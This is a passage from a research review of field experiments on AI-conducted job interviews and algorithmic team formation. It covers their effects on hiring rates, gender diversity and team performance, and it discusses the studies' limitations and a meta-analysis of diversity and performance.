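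The recruiters seem to have formed an early impression and kept to it. Their scores for later answers correlated at more than 0.8 with their score for the first answer, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Their scores also became less predictive later in the day. There were only four recruiters, so these patterns may not apply to recruiters in general.

Getting a job elsewhere is an imperfect measure of ability, because it depends on other employers' preferences and biases. Some of those employers may have used the same popular interview platform, so people with high AI scores might have found work partly because of those scores. The study has no data on how well anyone did their job.

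### When AI asks the questions but humans decide

AI can also conduct a live interview and leave the assessment to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human interviewer, and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two. Every applicant also took a standard test, and a human recruiter made each decision.

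| Outcome, as a share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The increase in offers is 1.03 percentage points, or 12%. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that most of PSG's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be worse. In the study's latest version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

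One likely reason for the extra offers is that the AI's interviews gave recruiters more information about applicants. The AI covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, while human interviewers covered 5.5. Recruiters may also have judged the AI's interviews more generously than their own. They knew who had conducted each interview, and they gave higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed.

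These results don't show whether hiring became more diverse, because the main figures for offers, job starts and retention combine men and women. Women made up 60% of applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and human interviews lead to offers for 52 women and 35 men. AI interviews would add about ten offers. Women's share of all offers would stay at 60% if the extra offers followed the same pattern, fall to 54% if all ten went to men, or rise to 64% if all ten went to women.

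The study's one result about gender comes from a survey after the interviews, in which 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, and they may differ from the rest. The survey also measured applicants' perceptions, and someone who was interviewed respectfully could still be rejected because of bias. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups.

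AI interviews deterred far fewer people here than recorded interviews did in the US. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a human. Among interviews assigned to AI, about 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. If refusals or failures were more common among, say, older applicants or people with strong accents, the tool could reduce diversity while increasing offers overall.

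*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian and Henkel state that PSG had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid position as PSG's chief AI economist and agreed to a further five-year research partnership.

### AI interview reports for software jobs

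*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI that interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes, rates their skills and produces a report for the recruiter. The AI belongs to micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the paper's four authors work.

In their first experiment, the researchers advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. They randomly divided these applicants between recruiters who saw the AI interview report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score. Hiring managers interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. About 46% of the finalists chosen with the report passed the interview, compared with 29% of the others.

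The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. The researchers randomly assigned about 70% to a process with an AI interview and the rest to ordinary résumé screening. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. The finalists' pass rate was 20 percentage points higher in the AI group, but with so few finalists the difference could be due to chance.

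Aka and colleagues compared each applicant's rank by AI score with their rank by résumé score. The third of applicants who gained most from the AI score averaged 2.7 years of experience, compared with 5.6 for the third who gained least. Those who gained most were also younger and less likely to have a master's degree. An AI interview could therefore help skilled people who lack the usual credentials. Measuring diversity only by sex and race would miss this effect.

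The effect on women is much less certain. Only a quarter of the people invited in the second experiment completed the AI interview, and women were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points more likely than men to drop out. The main results don't compare the sex or race of the finalists, and 35 people per group would be too few for a useful comparison. If about a quarter of finalists were women, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points.

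The process also moved work to applicants. The researchers estimate that candidates spent about 53 extra hours for each hour it saved recruiters. That time might be harder to find for people with caring duties or a second job, although the study did not test this.

### Can a tool remove race and gender from assessment?

Drage and Mackereth (2022) argue in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* that no tool can take race and gender out of an assessment, although some vendors say their tools are fair because they do this. They examined the marketing material of hiring software companies, mainly Retorio, myInterview and HireVue. Retorio described its models as "blind to age, gender, or skin color". Another company, Censia, offered an anonymous mode that recruiters could switch on and off, but acknowledged that this could not eliminate bias.

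Drage and Mackereth regard race and gender as systems of power that shape people's lives and how others see them. On this view, deleting a name or a photograph leaves most of the influence of race and gender in place. People show seemingly neutral qualities, such as being outgoing, in different ways, and employers learned to recognise these qualities in workplaces where white men set the standard.

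They also argue that these tools help create the traits they are supposed to detect. They cite a German broadcaster's test in which Retorio's personality scores changed when the applicant changed clothes. They warn that buying a "diversity tool" can distract an employer from harassment, unfair pay or a culture that drives people out.

The field experiments support part of this argument. The AI that scored recorded interviews used only transcripts without names, yet it gave women higher scores than men, so using only transcripts doesn't make a tool neutral. The results from the Philippines also fit the claim that assessment shapes the person being assessed. Applicants asked fewer questions when AI interviewed them, and in the group interviewed by humans, recruiters were less likely to make offers to applicants who asked many.

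The experiments also show that, in practice, a tool doesn't have to remove gender completely to improve on human recruiters. Evaluators in the first experiment stopped marking women down when the researchers hid their names, even though the typed answers could still have reflected gender. In the recorded interviews, the AI shortlisted more women and minority candidates than professional recruiters did. Drage and Mackereth, who studied what vendors say rather than what their tools do, accept that such tools may help employers recruit more diverse workforces.

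Their warning about workplace culture is harder to answer, because these experiments say almost nothing about how people fared at work after being hired.

### Results that nobody has reported by group

The experiments follow applicants to different points, but their main results by sex or race stop earlier.

| Study | Latest outcome measured | Latest main result by sex or race |
|---|---|---|
| Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci | Evaluators' scores | Evaluators' scores, by sex |
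| Avery and colleagues (2026) | Employment a year later, at any employer | Shortlists, by sex and race |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Retention and productivity in the job | Reported gender discrimination |
| Aka and colleagues | New jobs on LinkedIn after five months | Completion of the AI interview, by sex |

Cowgill's earlier field experiment came closer to testing whether AI tools make hiring more diverse, because it measured the hiring of non-traditional candidates. Li and colleagues estimated hiring by race only from archived applications.

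Jabarian and Henkel could probably provide a first answer from their records from the Philippines. They had data on applicants' gender, and 763 people in the human group and 2,653 in the AI group started work. That is enough to estimate the difference between the groups in women's share of new staff to within about four percentage points. They could also check whether women and men were equally likely to stay for a month.

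Longer studies that track pay and promotion could reveal gaps that hiring figures miss. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell of a public employment service that used a partly automated process from 2017 to 2022. Overall results looked equal across about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies, but a closer breakdown showed differences by salary, by age and between people who belonged to more than one group. Similarly, a tool could help a firm hire equal numbers of men and women while placing the women in its lower-paid jobs.

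The results may also be unusually favourable because the companies chose to take part. PSG and micro1 agreed to have their hiring studied, and the interview platform worked with the researchers who tested its scores. A company that suspects its tool is biased has less reason to agree to a trial. Nobody has run a comparable experiment at firms that did not volunteer.

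## Do recommended teams become more diverse, and do they work better?

Re-ranking a list of potential teammates can lead people to invite others who differ from them. In the main experiment on this, teams formed from re-ranked lists also did more original work than teams formed from ordinary lists. But the two kinds of team did not clearly differ in diversity, so something else may explain the difference in originality. Across hundreds of other studies, the average link between a team's diversity and its performance is close to zero.

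### Four ways to form a team

*Shaping Collaborations with Algorithms* (Gomez-Zara, Kam and colleagues, 2024; final version published October 2026) compared four ways of forming four-person teams. The 332 participants were students, university staff and local residents. Each joined one of 13 online sessions of 20 to 50 people, and they worked in 83 teams.

| How the team formed | Who chose the members | Did the algorithm consider diversity? | Teams |
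|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The system | No | 20 |
| Assignment for maximum diversity | The system | Yes | 19 |
| Free choice from recommendations | Participants | No | 25 |
| Choice from re-ranked recommendations | Participants | Yes | 19 |

Participants who chose their own teammates had ten minutes to search the system and exchange invitations. Every team then made materials to recruit volunteers to drive cancer patients to hospital. The task took 20 minutes according to the 2024 draft and about 30 according to the published paper. Ten marketing and communication students rated how original and unique the materials were on a five-point scale.

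### How the system scored diversity

For categories such as gender and race, the researchers used Blau's index:

Blau's index = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of the team in category i. For three men and one woman, the index is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375. It is zero for a team of one sex. It is 0.5 for two men and two women, the maximum with two categories. Three women and one man also score 0.375, so the index measures how mixed a team is but not which group is in the minority.

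The researchers measured diversity in age and six task-relevant skills by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. If four people rate their design skills at 1, 1, 5 and 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, which gives 0.67. If all four rate themselves at 5, the result is zero. On any one skill, a team of two experts and two novices therefore scores higher for diversity than a team of four experts.

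The system combined these figures into a diversity score for each candidate, based on how much that person would change the searcher's current team. It also calculated a fit score from what the searcher asked for. Searchers rated the importance of each criterion from −3 to +3, and the system multiplied each rating by the candidate's score on that criterion and added up the results. Ordinary lists ranked people by fit alone. Re-ranked lists used:

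ranking score = fit score × diversity score

Suppose two men are looking for a designer. Tom has a fit score of 0.9 and a diversity score of 0.4, and Maria has 0.7 and 0.6. Tom comes first on the ordinary list, but Maria comes first on the re-ranked list, where multiplying the two scores gives her 0.42 and him 0.36. Unlike LinkedIn's re-ranking for recruiters, this method has no target share for any group.

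### More varied invitations, but similar teams

The re-ranking changed whom people invited. With re-ranked lists, a diversity score one standard deviation higher multiplied a candidate's odds of being invited by about 2.3, after the researchers accounted for the candidate's place on the list. With ordinary lists, the score made no clear difference. People in both groups favoured candidates near the top of the list and candidates of their own gender.

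The finished teams differed much less. The researchers measured surface-level diversity by adding up each team's scores for demographic traits such as gender, age and race. Teams assigned for diversity averaged about 2.13, clearly higher than the other teams in the table below.

| How the team formed | Surface-level diversity | Gender diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment for maximum diversity | 2.13 | 0.83 |
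| Choice from re-ranked recommendations | 1.63 | 0.59 |
| Free choice from recommendations | 1.51 | 0.43 |

Chance could easily explain the gap of 0.12 between the two kinds of self-chosen team. With so few teams, the margin of error is about 0.37 in either direction. The re-ranked lists could therefore have made teams noticeably more diverse or slightly less diverse, and the experiment was too small to tell which. The four methods also produced no clear differences in deep-level diversity, which the researchers measured using the six skills.

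The gender scores exceed 0.5, so the researchers must have rescaled Blau's index. If they doubled it to give a maximum of 1, random teams from this group, which was two-thirds women, would average about 0.66. On that assumption, people who chose teammates freely sorted themselves by gender, and re-ranking may have undone part of this sorting without making teams more mixed than random assignment would.

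### Did diversity cause the better work?

Teams that chose from re-ranked lists received the highest ratings, scoring just under half a point more than freely chosen teams on the five-point scale (0.49 in the 2024 draft). The difference was statistically significant. Teams assigned for diversity were by far the most diverse but did not score clearly higher than freely chosen ones.

If diversity alone improved the work, the assigned teams should have benefited most. Gomez-Zara and colleagues suggest in the draft that there is a "Goldilocks" level, where people benefit from some diversity as long as they also have a say in who joins. The assigned teams had more trouble communicating. Of three possible teammates, their members reported communicating with 0.52 fewer than members of random teams did and 0.47 fewer than members of freely chosen teams did. Teams from re-ranked lists showed no clear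 drop in communication.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The re-ranked lists may have helped in a way the diversity scores don't capture, for example by bringing together a useful combination of skills. The researchers also fitted a statistical model relating the team-formation method, team dynamics and performance. In that model, the combination of choice and re-ranking was still directly linked to better work after accounting for the measured team dynamics, but the model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

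The difference in ratings could also come from differences between the sessions. The researchers assigned whole sessions to a method, so each method had only about three sessions. If one session attracted unusually creative people or went more smoothly, all its teams would tend to get higher ratings. Analysing the 83 teams as if they were independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

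The ratings covered originality and uniqueness, which might especially benefit from varied ideas. They didn't measure whether the materials would have recruited more drivers. An employer can therefore treat re-ranking as a promising way to form teams for short creative tasks, but this experiment is weak evidence that making a team more diverse improves its work.

### When people already know each other

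Fewer than eight of the participants in that experiment knew one another. Colleagues usually do, which could make them less likely to follow a recommendation. Twyman, Newman and colleagues studied this in *Teammate Invitation Networks* (2021) with 410 students on a course that two universities ran jointly in 2014 and 2015. The students had five days to form teams for a 12-week project. They told the system what kind of teammates they wanted, and it ranked everyone else on the course by how well each person matched that description.

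Students had 5.3 times the odds of inviting someone in the first year, and 4.2 times in the second, if that person was among their top ten recommendations. Having worked together before mattered far more, raising the odds 17-fold in the first year and 47-fold in the second. Students invited 29% of the people they had worked with before (105 of 362), compared with 8% of those the system recommended (309 of 3,842). A recommendation made less difference when the two had already worked together, though this result was less consistent when the researchers counted only the top seven or fewer results as recommendations.

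These figures probably overstate the system's influence, because the recommendations followed the students' preferences. A student who asked for a skilled writer might have invited the same person without a ranked list. The experiment with re-ranked lists is better evidence that order matters, because the researchers changed the order without changing what participants asked for.

Re-inviting trusted colleagues can also make a team less mixed by gender, even when the person choosing doesn't consider gender. Women in the course were more likely to invite other women, but this tendency disappeared once Twyman and colleagues accounted for recommendations and past collaboration. This may be because students had disproportionately worked with others of their own gender.

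*In search of diverse and connected teams* describes an algorithm that can quickly find teams that are diverse but still include some existing relationships. Such teams might avoid some of the communication problems that arose when the system put strangers together, but finding them doesn't show that they work better.

### Telling people about diversity

Participants did not know that the system was re-ranking their lists for diversity. An employer might prefer to tell people about the re-ranking, because doing it secretly limits their control over whom they work with and they may stop trusting the tool if they find out. But telling people could change the result.

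The evidence is mixed on whether recommended teams become more diverse or work better. In a 2020 experiment by Gómez-Zará and colleagues, *The Impact of Displaying Diversity Information on the Formation of Self-assembling Teams*, showing people diversity information about potential teammates discouraged them from making diverse choices. The researchers cite this as evidence that openly pointing out differences can be counterproductive.

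By contrast, *The Impact of Digital Nudging Techniques* (Vinella, Mosch and colleagues, 2022) found that 120 crowd workers, people who do short paid tasks online, were more likely to choose diverse teammates when shown personalised diversity information. The workers' gender, their region of origin and the order in which potential teammates appeared also predicted their choices. An employer should therefore test a diversity display on its own staff before relying on it.

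### Diversity and performance across hundreds of studies

A single experiment can find a large effect by chance, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, is a better guide to what diversity usually does. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combines 2,638 results from 615 reports. The researchers searched in 13 languages and registered their methods before they had the results.

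The table shows the average correlations they found. The last column converts each correlation into a probability, assuming that diversity and performance are normally distributed. If the two were unrelated, the probability would be 50%.

| Type of diversity | Results | Average correlation with performance | Chance that a team in the more diverse half is also in the better-performing half |
|---|---|---|---|
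| Demographic, such as gender, age and race | 1,105 | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive, such as education and values | 747 | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related, such as function and length of service | 786 | 0.042 | 51.3% |
| All types | 2,638 | 0.024 | 50.8% |

All of these averages are statistically distinguishable from zero, but they are too small to matter much in practice. The individual correlations also vary widely. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of them lie between −0.17 and 0.22, or a chance of 45 to 57% on the same measure. Diversity may therefore help some teams and hurt others, and the researchers could explain little of this variation.

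The type of task seems to matter somewhat. The links between diversity and performance were more positive for complex or creative work, though complexity made no clear difference for demographic diversity. *Diversity in Teams* (Darova and Duchene, 2024) reports an experiment in higher education in which demographic diversity improved performance on creative tasks but reduced it on standard ones. The re-ranking experiment used a creative task, a recruitment campaign, so its result might not apply to routine work such as processing invoices.

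Team diversity may also benefit members in their later individual work. *Team Diversity and Individual Performance*, a field experiment by Homroy and Soo, found no short-term effect of diversity on team performance. But people who had worked in teams with more nationalities later did slightly better individually. Gender diversity had no such effect.

One theory is that the average is so small because diversity has opposite effects that partly cancel out. Different backgrounds can give a team more information, but people may also divide their teammates into "us" and "them". *It's about the process, not the product*, a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, found that demographic diversity was linked to more of this division, but found no support for a link with information elaboration, meaning how fully teams share and discuss what they know.

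Much of the evidence comes from unusual teams, with top management teams accounting for 43% of the data that Wallrich and colleagues used. Only 9% of the results on demographic diversity concern race or ethnicity. Most of the data are also correlational, so they don't show what would happen if an employer changed a team's make-up.

An employer that uses a recommender to diversify its teams should not assume they will perform better, but it has little reason to expect them to perform worse. Wallrich and colleagues point out that the moral and legal case for equal opportunities doesn't depend on whether diverse teams do better.

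### Who speaks, who does what, and who would work together again

A diverse team can perform well while ignoring some of its members, so inclusion needs separate measures, such as who speaks to whom. After the task, Gomez-Zara and colleagues asked participants which teammates they had communicated with often. Members of teams assigned for diversity reported less of this communication, which is a warning sign, as is one member's comment: "I really wanted to share my ideas but I didn't feel comfortable".

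But an average can't show whether a team excluded anyone. Suppose three members of a four-person team all talk to one another and nobody talks to the fourth. The average member talks to 1.5 teammates. In another team, Ana talks with Ben, Ben with Carl, and Carl with Dina. The average is again 1.5, but everyone has someone to talk to. To measure inclusion, researchers need to report how many people had no one to talk to, and whether women or members of a minority were more often among them.

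People can also talk a great deal without feeling heard. *Do diverse teams work better?* (Contreras, Koehler and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom experiment that looked at how student teams with different mixes of gender and language performed, and whether the students felt heard. An employer could ask its staff in a short survey whether they feel heard.

Researchers could also measure how teams divide the work. When language models assigned students to roles, they put men in core development more often than women with the same skills. People might do something similar within a team formed by a recommender. In the re-ranking experiment, members reported whom they saw as leaders and followers, and comparing those answers by gender and race would be a useful start. Researchers could then use the recordings or the finished slides to find out who did the design work and who took the notes,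 which the answers would not show.

For student teams, it also matters who learns from the work. *FERN* (Kalantzi, Polyzou and Karypis, 2020) proposes an algorithm that forms teams so that members of different protected groups have an equal opportunity to benefit from working together. The paper tests the algorithm on datasets, which doesn't show whether students in such teams would learn more equally.

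A third measure is whether members would work with the same team again. In the 2024 draft, participants were less willing to do so when they were more conscious of differences in traits such as skills. Teams whose members were more willing also tended to produce better work. Members answered after the task and may have liked their team more when the task had gone well, so this doesn't show that willingness improved the work.

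Willingness to stay together is also an imperfect sign of inclusion. Four similar people may be eager to repeat a comfortable project, and three members of a mixed team may want to continue without the fourth. Asking each person which teammates they would choose again would reveal that exclusion, which a team average would hide.

Wallrich and colleagues planned to test whether diversity helps more in teams with an inclusive climate or psychological safety, the sense that members can speak up without being punished. They had to drop both tests because too few studies reported these conditions. A lack of inclusion could be one reason diversity helps some teams and not others, but the meta-analysis couldn't test this.

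Neither of the two main studies of recommenders followed workplace teams over months. The teams in the laboratory experiment worked together for half an hour at most, and its authors call for research on longer-term teams in organisations. The students' project lasted 12 weeks, but Twyman and colleagues analysed only the invitations, not who ended up in each team or how the teams got on. The meta-analysis gives little support to the 2024 draft's suggestion that diverse teams might need more time to learn to work together. It found much the same link between diversity and performance in short-lived and long-lived teams.
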